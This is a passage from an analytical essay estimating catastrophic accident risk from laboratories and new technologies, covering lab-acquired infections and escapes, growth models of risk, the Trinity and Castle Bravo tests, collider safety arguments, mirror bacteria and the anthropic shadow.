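|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim and Lewis, 1975–2016 | Accidents and deliberate acts | 71 events | Unknown |
| Blacksell and colleagues, 2000–2021 | Published infections | 309 people | Unknown |
| US select-agent reports, 2004–2010 | Reported releases | 639 releases, 11 infections | About 10,600 workers |
| Balbontin and colleagues, 2016–2022 | Compulsory reports of exposure | 361 incidents, 25 infections | 6,795 licence-years |

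Between 2016 and 2022, Canadian licences rose from 835 to 1,048 while exposure incidents fell from 43 to 39, so the rate fell from 5.2 to 3.7 incidents per 100 licences. In the terms used for roads and aviation, b would be about 1.4, meaning safety improved faster than the number of licences grew. But the rate reached 9.4 in 2018 and was still 6.1 in 2019. The drop came in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted ordinary work, so it may not reflect lasting progress.

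The longer record is no clearer. *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* reports that the yearly number of infections has gradually fallen since 1965, but also that the older surveys lack the figures needed to calculate an infection rate. Manheim and Lewis find the trend ambiguous in surveys covering 1979 to 2015.

### Escapes that reached the public

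At least one pandemic probably began with a laboratory sample. In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union and infected millions of people. It was almost identical to strains from around 1950. A virus that had been spreading for those 27 years would have changed a great deal, so this one had presumably been frozen for most of that time.

How the virus got out is disputed. It may have infected a laboratory worker, or a vaccine trial may have used live virus that wasn't weakened enough. Manheim and Lewis list the release as an accident but class the type of programme as unclear. If a vaccine trial was the cause, the release would still be a catastrophic accident when the threshold is a global pandemic, but the number of laboratories would be the wrong measure of exposure. According to Sotos, the virus's descendants circulated for about 30 years.

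The SARS escapes of 2003 and 2004 are much better documented. After the original epidemic ended, researchers caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The Singapore case was a student who had been working with a West Nile virus sample contaminated with SARS. Investigators found poor training and record-keeping. Officials traced 84 contacts and quarantined 25 of them, and nobody else fell ill.

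The Beijing escape is the only one of the three known to have spread beyond the laboratory's staff, and it killed the mother of one researcher. Accounts differ on the type of laboratory and the number of cases. Manheim and Lewis write that two researchers caught the virus in a BSL-2 laboratory, and cite sources that give either six or 11 further cases in the community. Garbuglia and colleagues describe four cases from a BSL-3 laboratory. Health officials contained the outbreak, but SARS was relatively easy to contain because people without symptoms hardly ever passed it on.

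Investigators have not established whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but the group could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared the necessary information.

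### From one exposure to a pandemic

A pandemic from a laboratory infection requires several things to go wrong in turn. Published figures allow a rough estimate for each step:

1. A worker comes into contact with a pathogen. In Canada this happened about 5.3 times a year per 100 licences.
2. The worker becomes infected. There were 25 suspected or confirmed infections from 361 incidents, or 6.9%. Together, the first two steps give an infection rate of about 0.37% per laboratory per year, close to the 0.3% that Merler and colleagues cite for the risk of a release.
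3. The infection grows into an outbreak. The earlier figure from Cohen and colleagues, without routine testing, is 42%.
4. The outbreak becomes a pandemic. Cohen and colleagues cite a later estimate by Klotz for 14 laboratories that worked on modified bird flu. He put the chance of a release within five years at 15.8% and the chance of a pandemic at about 2.5%, so about 16% of releases would cause one. To be consistent with the third step, about 38% of outbreaks would have to become pandemics.

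Multiplying these together gives the chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year:

0.053 × 0.069 × 0.42 × 0.38 ≈ 0.0006

This is about one in 1,700. The table applies it to larger numbers of laboratories.

| Laboratories | Chance of a pandemic in 1 year | In 10 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 14 | 0.8% | 8% | 34% |
| 100 | 6% | 44% | 95% |

The rate cannot apply to every BSL-3 laboratory, because the 3,515 of them would then cause about two pandemics a year. It could only be right for the much smaller number that handle viruses able to cause a pandemic, and the historical record barely tests it for those laboratories. If 100 of them had worked for 20 years at this rate, there would be a 31% chance that none had caused a pandemic.

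The third step depends heavily on the virus and on how people respond. Merler and colleagues simulated the escape of a new influenza strain from a laboratory in the Netherlands, starting with one infected worker. Without any response, the chance of a large outbreak was about 25% if each case infected 1.1 other people on average, and over 80% if each infected more than two.

They then added a strong response, in which officials isolated the laboratory, quarantined its workers' households, traced contacts and closed most schools within 30 kilometres. This reduced the chance of an outbreak to less than 10% if each case infected fewer than 1.5 people. Most of the remaining risk came from escapes that nobody noticed in time.

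In Merler and colleagues' simulations, an escape in a rural area was three to five times less likely to lead to a global outbreak. But about three-quarters of BSL-4 laboratories are in or near cities, according to King's College London.

Routine staff testing would also help with the third step. Besides weekly tests, Cohen and colleagues simulated five tests a week, which cut the chance of an outbreak to 12–19%. In the example of 14 laboratories over ten years, the chance of a pandemic would fall from 8% to about 4–6% with weekly tests and 2–4% with five a week. Each extra day between a positive test and isolation raised the odds of an outbreak by about 15%.

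High-containment laboratories don't usually test staff who have no symptoms. Some researchers told Cohen and colleagues that managers may think existing precautions are enough, or may worry about cost and false alarms. The simulations didn't include false alarms, but in practice these would greatly outnumber real infections. A laboratory that tests 20 people every week, with 0.5% of tests wrongly positive, would have about five false alarms a year, compared with one real infection every 270 years at the Canadian rate. A quick second test would rule out most of the false alarms, so they seem manageable.

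### Why these estimates could be far off

The infection rate may overstate the risk in the laboratories that matter most. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha et al., 2022) describes nine incidents, six of which involved *Salmonella* or *E. coli*. Most laboratories handle these bacteria with far fewer precautions than researchers use for a modified influenza virus. But an airborne virus may be harder to avoid than bacteria that usually have to be swallowed to infect someone.

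The rate may also be too low, because people have reasons not to report accidents. Workers may expect blame, laboratories may lose funding, and governments may want to protect their reputations. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents.

Klotz's figures are also slightly inconsistent. Cohen and colleagues give his release rate as 0.3% per laboratory per year, which implies a 19% chance of a release from 14 laboratories in five years, rather than 15.8%. The difference is trivial compared with the other uncertainties.

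Some accidents bypass the chain. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped through a damaged waste pipe at a high-containment site in Britain. In 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, accidentally contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with a deadly one and sent it to another laboratory.

The most alarming case of this kind may be from 2004–05, when routine test kits containing H2N2 influenza went to thousands of laboratories in the United States and elsewhere. H2N2 had caused the 1957 pandemic and had not circulated since the late 1960s, so most younger people had no immunity to it. Nobody is known to have caught it from the kits. But a calculation that treats each laboratory as an independent risk can't account for a single mistake that exposes thousands of laboratories at once, as this one did.

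More high-containment laboratories could also reduce the risk. If researchers would otherwise study the same viruses in ordinary laboratories, a new BSL-3 facility makes the work safer. Laboratories also develop vaccines and identify natural outbreaks. Sierra Leone, for example, got its first permanent BSL-3 laboratory in 2015, with Chinese help, because of the Ebola epidemic. The case for more laboratories is strongest when they diagnose diseases that are already spreading, and weaker when they make new strains that might otherwise never exist. There are no accident records for organisms that don't exist yet, such as mirror bacteria, whose reversed molecules immune systems might not detect.

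### If the number of groups keeps growing

The chain above uses a fixed number of laboratories. Sotos's model of civilisation-ending technology is the simplest way to see what happens as more people gain access. Its formula for the chance of at least one catastrophe within T years is the earlier one, with n groups instead of N units and a yearly probability p per group instead of λ × q:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

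*The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, an unpublished draft by Shovelain and Turchin (2018), starts from the same equation. In its example, 100 groups each have a p of one in 100,000. Together they have a yearly risk of about one in 1,000, which adds up to about 10% over 100 years and 95% over 3,000.

If n starts at n₀ and grows at a steady rate r, the total number of group-years after T years is n₀(e^(rT) − 1)/r instead of n₀T. The table shows how this changes the same example.

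| Growth in the number of groups | Years until the risk reaches 10% | Years until it reaches 50% | Groups by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 693 | 100 |
| 2% a year | 57 | 135 | 1,500 |
| Doubling every 10 years | 31 | 56 | 4,900 |
| Doubling every 2 years | 10 | 16 | 24,000 |

Fast growth also makes safety improvements less valuable. Making each group ten times as safe delays the 50% point by over 6,000 years if the number of groups stays constant, but by less than seven years if the number doubles every two years.

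Shovelain and Turchin conclude that the risk could go from negligible to overwhelming within a single "dangerous decade", climbing from about 1% to 99% in ten years. Their draft still contains questions about whether the equations are right, and the calculation has some errors. The growth formula starts with one group instead of 100, and the number doubles every 1.4 years instead of every two as stated. The calculation also counts every group as if it had existed from the beginning. With the last two errors corrected, the climb takes about 16 years.

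The risk still rises quickly after the correction, but only because the number of groups is assumed to keep doubling every two years. The number of high-containment laboratories has grown far more slowly. The rise from 38 to 51 BSL-4 laboratories is about 2.5% a year, and even the comparison of 25 with 69, which includes planned laboratories, implies a doubling time of about seven years. A two-year doubling might be more realistic for cheap equipment that people could use outside established institutions. Shovelain and Turchin discuss amateur biologists with this in mind, but they don't show that the number of people able to cause a catastrophe is growing that fast.

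The weakest assumption is that p stays constant, which Sotos thinks is unlikely in a real civilisation. If p halved whenever n doubled, the total risk would stay at one in 1,000 a year. With 2% annual growth in the number of groups, safety would have to improve by about 2% a year, well below the 7% a year that airlines have achieved for passengers. If the number of groups doubled every two years, safety would have to improve by 29% a year, far faster than it has in aviation or on the roads.

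Better defences could also reduce the risk. Sotos counts only the groups whose technology could get past existing defences, so a good vaccine would reduce that number even if nobody became more careful. He doubts that defences would keep up, because people would have to develop, manufacture and distribute a remedy before an outbreak got out of control. Shovelain and Turchin suggest that smaller catastrophes might also limit the risk by coming first and halting technological progress.

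Both models include intentional catastrophes as well as accidents. Sotos defines his probability as covering every reason for a catastrophe, "intended or not", from hatred and mental illness to incompetence and unsafe design. Shovelain and Turchin choose to ignore motives. If half of p came from accidents, the accident risk in their example would be about 5% over 100 years instead of 10%, but there is no evidence for any particular share. The accidental and intentional parts of p would probably also change in different ways, because training and better equipment can make accidents rarer but may make a malicious person more capable.

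### Are newcomers less careful?

The probability p could also rise as a technology spreads, if new operators are more careless than existing ones. CNAS and Sagan expected new military powers to be more careless, and there is some reason to expect the same of new laboratories. King's College London found that most planned BSL-4 laboratories will be in countries that score relatively low on governance and stability. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, 32 of the 34 African countries that reported having a BSL-3 laboratory lack biosafety regulations, legislation or compulsory training.

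Differences in safety standards could matter as much as the number of laboratories. Suppose 100 laboratories each have a 0.3% chance of an infection per year, and 50 new ones open with three times that rate. The number of laboratories rises by 50%, but the expected number of infections rises by 150%, from 0.3 to 0.75 a year.

But laboratories in countries with weak laws may still work carefully. The biosafety scores from King's College London measure whether a country has suitable rules, and, as Tieman and colleagues point out, they don't measure whether anyone follows or enforces them. A new laboratory may also have better equipment than an old one, and foreign partners often help to train its staff.

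Well-established institutions have had serious accidents too. The CDC had decades of experience when it sent out the contaminated flu sample, and in the same year its staff failed to inactivate anthrax bacteria properly. Most of the accidents that Manheim and Lewis list are American, probably because more American records are public.

The evidence about individual workers is also mixed. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a survey in which 43% of students answered questions about laboratory ventilation correctly, compared with 69% of laboratory workers. Yet most of the infected people in El Jaouhari and colleagues' study were highly educated and had years of experience with pathogens. Experienced people may do more of the dangerous work, so this doesn't show that experience is useless. To compare them with beginners, we would need the number of infections per hour of similar work, which the Canadian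 reports don't give.

Students and new technicians work in places with supervisors, safety rules and someone to call after an accident. In Canada, 92% of exposed people received treatment or a medical consultation. People who work alone, including novices who rely on AI systems for help, would have none of this support, and their accidents would be less likely to be recorded.

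## New technologies with no accident record

An accident rate comes from many uses of the same technology, so a technology that has never been used doesn't have one. Before the first use, people have to rely on theory, calculations and smaller experiments. Researchers call the risk of a first use a transition risk. People take it once per invention, unlike the risk of running a reactor, which continues for as long as the reactor runs. Faster discovery would mean more transition risks per decade, so it matters how large they are and how well anyone can estimate them in advance.

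### The first nuclear explosion

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The energy released could then heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the world. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train from Berkeley to discuss the risk with Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot gases lose energy. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the probability was very low.

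Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists couldn't rule out that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The physicists went ahead with the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in July 1945.

Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a secret report the next year. It has three steps:

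1. They calculated how fast fusion would release energy in air at different temperatures. As they had no measurements, they estimated the chance of fusion from the size of the nuclei, and made assumptions that exaggerated the danger.
2. They calculated how fast the hot air would lose energy as X-rays, which escape easily because air is transparent to them.
3. They divided the losses by the gains to get a "safety factor". If it is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out.

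The safety factor was always above 1, but it fell as the temperature rose. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes a passage that puts it at about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, which is over 100 billion degrees. Real bombs heat the air to a few million degrees, so the margin for a real bomb was much larger than 1.6, if the model was right. The report still called for more research, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

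In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than Teller had assumed. The calculation was right, but they confirmed its most uncertain part only years after the first nuclear explosions.

### Castle Bravo

Scientists at Los Alamos were less successful when they later estimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb code-named Castle Bravo, which they tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Their best guess was equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT (6 megatons), according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The actual yield was 15 megatons, 2.5 times as much.

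The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits and produces tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, which fuses with the deuterium. Only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The designers treated the rest, lithium-7, as practically inert, but the explosion's fast neutrons split it too, producing much more tritium than the designers had expected.

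*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calls this a failure of the model rather than the theory. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

Radioactive fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, and a Japanese fisherman died. People often blame this on the unexpected yield, but Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history for a US defence agency, show that this is mostly wrong. Eleven days before the test, the designers had sent a telegram giving 15 megatons as an upper limit for safety planning. William Ogle, who led the scientists at the test site, had told his staff to allow for even more. His caution may have saved the lives of people near the explosion. (The Nuclear Weapon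 Archive gives the estimated maximum as 8 megatons, but Kunkle and Ristvet cite the original telegram.)

Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that fallout would have reached the islands even at the predicted yield, because the cloud would have been almost as large. The winds were only about 10 degrees off the forecast, a normal error but in the wrong direction. The planners seem to have allowed for a large error in the physics but not for a normal error in the weather forecast.

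### Colliders

Particle colliders smash beams of particles together at close to the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened on Long Island, some people worried that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible. As *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts, he then raised a different possibility himself, that the collider might produce "strangelets". These are hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert any nucleus they touched into more of the same, until they had consumed the Earth.

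The main evidence against collider disasters comes from cosmic rays. These particles from space, often with more energy than any collider can produce, have been hitting the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them. But the comparison isn't exact, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would probably fly off too fast to do much harm, while one made in a collider's head-on collision could be slow enough to react with ordinary matter.

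Dar and colleagues dealt with this in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets from these collisions would slow down and end up in new stars, which they would destroy. Dar and colleagues used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate that the risk from RHIC was less than two in a billion per year of operation.

Black holes became a more serious question with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, because some theorists thought it might make tiny ones. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once, but nobody had observed a black hole evaporate, so in 2008 Giddings and Mangano considered what would happen if they didn't. They argued that such black holes would probably keep their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would get stuck inside the Earth and other bodies. They also showed that if stable black holes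 could consume the Earth quickly, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found no danger from black holes, strangelets or two other hypothetical hazards. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano said in a talk at Oxford that the probability of a black-hole disaster was less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The LHC has been colliding particles since 2009 without any such disaster.

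### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues object to taking figures like Mangano's at face value. Such a figure is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is sound, but the argument might contain a mistake. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so they give it a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, they think a catastrophe is unlikely, and put the chance at one in 1,000 again. The total is then:

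0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

This is one in a million, or 1,000 times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if the report's estimate were 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would hardly change.

A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if they examined all papers as closely as the top journals do. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. The argument by Dar and colleagues has around 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw overall.

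Five years after RHIC started running, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in that argument in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are, so the Earth's survival is not enough to show that it was never in much danger. But after correcting for this, they put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion per year, even lower than the original limit.

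As this case shows, a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed may be tiny, and the total chance of disaster depends heavily on it. The table uses the same example, with a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster | Share of the total due to a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 99.9% |
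| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% |

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed and that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the experiment would be acceptable only if the chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, were below 0.15%. They think it would be overconfident to assume the chance is that low without a further argument.

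But 0.15% seems quite high for the destruction of the Earth by a black hole. The LHC would have to make black holes, and they would have to be stable and grow quickly, even though cosmic rays have not destroyed the stars in the same way. If the argument against one of these conditions were mistaken, the arguments against the others would still hold. Ord and colleagues accept that independent arguments help a great deal, although, as with safeguards, one mistake can defeat several arguments that rely on the same physics.

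Another objection is that worrying about tiny probabilities would rule out almost anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls this problem "Pascal's mugging", as the literature usually does. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it. Their formula is most useful when someone has described specifically how the disaster could happen, as Teller did in 1942.

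### An urn of inventions

These cases each concern one technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers the risk from inventing many, which he compares to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning they also do harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one mostly by luck, and they can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

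Much of Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is about misuse, such as what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. But one of its categories is technologies with a hidden danger that their inventors discover too late, and Bostrom discusses atmospheric ignition and Castle Bravo there.

If one invention in 1,000 were a black ball, the chance of at least one would be about 10% in 100 inventions and 63% in 1,000. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it could change, because some inventions, such as vaccines, make others less dangerous.

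David Manheim replied in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that a civilisation could collapse without drawing a black ball. New technologies make people dependent on complex systems with little slack, so a shock that earlier societies could have survived may become catastrophic. For example, a large solar storm in 1859 disrupted telegraphs, but a similar one today could damage the power grids that water, food and medical care depend on.

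Manheim worries that each new technology could add its own risk and also raise the share of accidents with existing technologies that become catastrophic (q). This is plausible, but connections can also make societies more robust. A country with a failed harvest can import food, which was much harder before railways and steamships. Whether the world is becoming more fragile overall depends on which effect is larger, and Manheim's paper doesn't measure either.

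### Mirror bacteria

The urn analogy is misleading if people can usually recognise a catastrophic technology before they develop it. They have sometimes identified possible dangers in advance. Teller thought of atmospheric ignition three years before Trinity, and physicists discussed strangelets before RHIC opened. More recently, scientists have warned about mirror bacteria, which no one has yet created.

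Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the reverse forms of these molecules. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it. It could use fewer nutrients, but it might still cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

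In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, and published a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal, but changed their minds after analysing the risks. The group estimated that nobody would be able to make one for at least a decade. They urged funders not to support research aimed at making one, but saw no need to stop work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

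Other organisations have since taken up the problem. On 31 July 2026 the research institute RAND published a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) explains that the usual approach of watching a technology develop and dealing with harms as they appear would not work, because a released organism might be impossible to contain. The strategy recommends that the United States start by working with China and other scientific powers, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. Specialists also met at a conference in Singapore in September 2026, according to kz24.news' Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

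Large gaps remain. The same article says The Economist had recently urged governments to agree not to fund the creation of mirror organisms, so there was presumably no such agreement yet. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict. It also says some scientists may go ahead anyway because they doubt the danger or think they can control it.

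The scientists could be right about the danger. British scientific advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but might also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. The most direct way to find out would be to make such a bacterium, which the scientists want to avoid.

The response to mirror bacteria is good evidence that scientists can foresee a major hazard and argue against their own research plans. But this was a fairly easy case. The danger follows from well-understood biology, there are many years left to act, and people can get most of the benefits from mirror molecules, without making a living mirror cell. If discovery speeds up, scientists may have less time between recognising a danger and being able to create it.

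A list of hazards that people foresaw also leaves out those they missed. Companies began to use chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators around 1930, partly because CFCs were safer than the toxic gases they replaced. Chemists didn't realise until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. People seem better at foreseeing sudden disasters with a clear cause than at foreseeing slow side effects, or details such as the behaviour of lithium-7.

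### What a clean record shows

Once people have used a technology many times without a catastrophe, they can start to estimate the risk from experience. If the chance of a catastrophe is p per use, and the uses are independent, the highest value of p that still gives at least a 5% chance of n uses without one is:

p ≈ 3 / n

According to the statistical rule of three, if an event has not happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n. Countries have set off around 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, and none has ignited it. This record alone would be compatible with a risk of up to 0.6%, or about one in 170, per explosion. Almost all our confidence that the risk is lower therefore comes from physics.

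The rule gives an upper limit rather than a best estimate, but the limit is often uncomfortably high. For example, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but those 81 years are compatible with a risk of up to 3.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war in the next 50 years would be about 85%.

The rule is even weaker for a series of different inventions. If 100 potentially dangerous inventions have turned out not to be black balls, up to 3% of such inventions could still be black balls. At that rate, the next 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The calculation also assumes that future inventions are like past ones, so the record is an even poorer guide if the next 100 are more powerful.

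Humans have survived natural risks for at least 200,000 years, a much longer and more reassuring record. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used this record to conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is very probably below one in 14,000, and likely below one in 87,000. They warned that it offers no similar reassurance about dangers our ancestors never faced, including any from new technologies.

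### Accidents with no survivors

A clean record may have a more basic problem. If an accident kills everyone, nobody is left to record it, so every surviving civilisation has a record without such accidents. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name. Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model of the same effect.

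Suppose a catastrophe strikes 50 of 100 Earth-like planets, and intelligent life survives on only five of those 50. Of the 55 planets that are still inhabited, five have had a catastrophe. If the inhabitants estimate the risk from that share, they will get 9% instead of the true 50%. If nobody ever survives such a catastrophe, they will get zero, whatever the true risk.

Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), disputes that this biases estimates of risk. An example by the philosopher John Leslie gives one reason for doubt. A prisoner faces a firing squad, and every marksman misses. If they had hit him, he would not be alive to notice, but he still has good reason to think that they missed on purpose.

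The same reasoning applies to a technology that is either perfectly safe or has a 50% chance each year of killing everyone. Before anyone uses it, the two possibilities seem equally likely. If it is dangerous, the chance of surviving five years is one in 32, so survivors should lower their estimate of the probability that it is dangerous from 50% to about 3%. Someone who thinks survival is no evidence would stay at 50%.

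Leslie's example seems convincing for a single planet. The case with many planets is less clear, because some would survive even if the technology were very dangerous, and philosophers disagree about whether people on a surviving planet should treat their survival as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in their estimate and thought it unlikely to make much difference.

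The disagreement matters only for accidents that leave almost nobody alive. Even a pandemic that killed 100 million people would leave about 99% of humanity to record it, so the shadow doesn't affect the accident records of aircraft, reactors or laboratories. It also doesn't affect evidence that people could have collected whether or not the Earth was in danger, such as measurements of how nitrogen nuclei fuse.

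Near misses can partly make up for the lack of an accident record, because people survive them. Nuclear false alarms are the best-known example. As with the precursors to reactor accidents, though, the risk estimate depends on how close each one came to disaster. In an invented example with 20 serious false alarms in 81 years, the risk of war would average 0.25% a year if each alarm had a 1% chance of starting one, and 2.5% if each had a 10% chance. Choosing between those figures is largely guesswork.

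The first use of a technology may produce no near misses. At Trinity, for example, nobody saw the atmosphere begin to ignite and then stop. People can test parts of the process separately, as the physicists at Oak Ridge did with nitrogen, but they have to know which parts matter. It would also help to know how often experts' safety calculations for new technologies have turned out to be wrong. The errors would include the calculations for Castle Bravo and Dar and colleagues' analysis of RHIC. Ord and colleagues could find no reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so they used retracted papers and wrong drug doses instead.

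## Whether faster progress adds risk or shortens it

Faster discovery means more first uses of new technologies per decade, but the total number of first uses may be the same in the end. People also spend less time with each generation of dangerous technology before something better replaces it. Faster progress could therefore reduce the total risk of a catastrophe, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

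In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner set out this argument formally. They model how the speed of progress affects the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe. Their model covers every human cause, including war and terrorism, so accidents are only part of the risk.

### Less time at each level of danger

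State risk comes from having a technology and accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. An air force that keeps nuclear-armed bombers in the air runs some risk of an accident every day, whether or not anyone invents anything new.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per year given that none has happened yet. It depends only on the level of technology, A, so they write it as δ(A). If technology advances at speed v, people spend 1/v years at each level, and the total risk is:

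total risk = ∫ (δ(A) / v) dA

The chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−total risk).

Suppose a dangerous stage of technology has a hazard of 0.5% a year and lasts 40 years. The hazard adds up to 0.2, which gives an 82% chance of getting through. At twice the speed, the stage lasts 20 years and the chance rises to 90%. The same reasoning works if the hazard is rising, because people reach the worst levels sooner but also leave them sooner.

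Nuclear weapons are a rough example. If long-range missiles had replaced bombers a few years earlier, the United States might have avoided some of its nuclear weapons accidents. Missiles brought their own dangers, but those would have come anyway.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also simulate a world in which technology grows by 2% a year and today's hazard is about 0.1% a year. That world has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology jumped ahead ten years, people would skip a decade of risk totaling about 1.1%. That would multiply the chance of survival by 1.011, raising it from 65% to about 65.7%.

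The gain is small for such a large leap because most of the danger in the simulation comes later. A 65% chance of survival corresponds to a total risk of 0.43. Only about 0.035 of that comes before the hazard peaks, around 2049, and the rest comes during a very slow decline. By contrast, permanently doubling the speed of progress would at least halve the total risk, raising the chance of survival to 80% or more.

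All this requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually. If it stays above some fixed level, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, however fast technology advances. For the same reason, stopping progress permanently is safe only if existing technology is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine repeatedly sending the world back to 1924, when the hazard was perhaps much lower. People would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century each time, and eventually one of them would presumably end in disaster.

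### Accidents that people survive

It makes sense to ask whether an existential catastrophe ever happens, because it can happen only once. But the number of accidents per century matters too when they kill thousands or even millions of people, since accidents of that size can happen again.

Suppose a technology causes one major accident every ten years, and people will eventually replace it with something either safer or more dangerous. The table shows the expected number of accidents over the next 100 years.

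| Accidents a year with the replacement | Replacement arrives after 50 years | Replacement arrives after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (safer) | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 (more dangerous) | 30 | 46 |

If the replacement is more dangerous and nothing better ever follows, faster progress adds 16 accidents over the century. If an existential hazard never falls, faster progress would not change the final outcome in the model, since a catastrophe is certain either way. But as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, faster progress can still shorten civilisation's life expectancy by bringing the catastrophe forward.

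People can also learn from survivable accidents. The formula for state risk assumes that the hazard at each level of technology doesn't depend on how long people have had it, which is wrong for aviation and steam boilers. Suppose each new generation of a technology starts with the same accident rate, which then falls by 7% a year, as the risk of death in flying has. If people replace the technology every 20 years, the average accident rate is about 53% of the starting rate. If they replace it every five years, the average is 84%. With faster replacement, each generation causes fewer accidents in total, but there are more accidents per year because people spend more of their time with technology they haven't yet learned to use safely.

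### Risk from each new step

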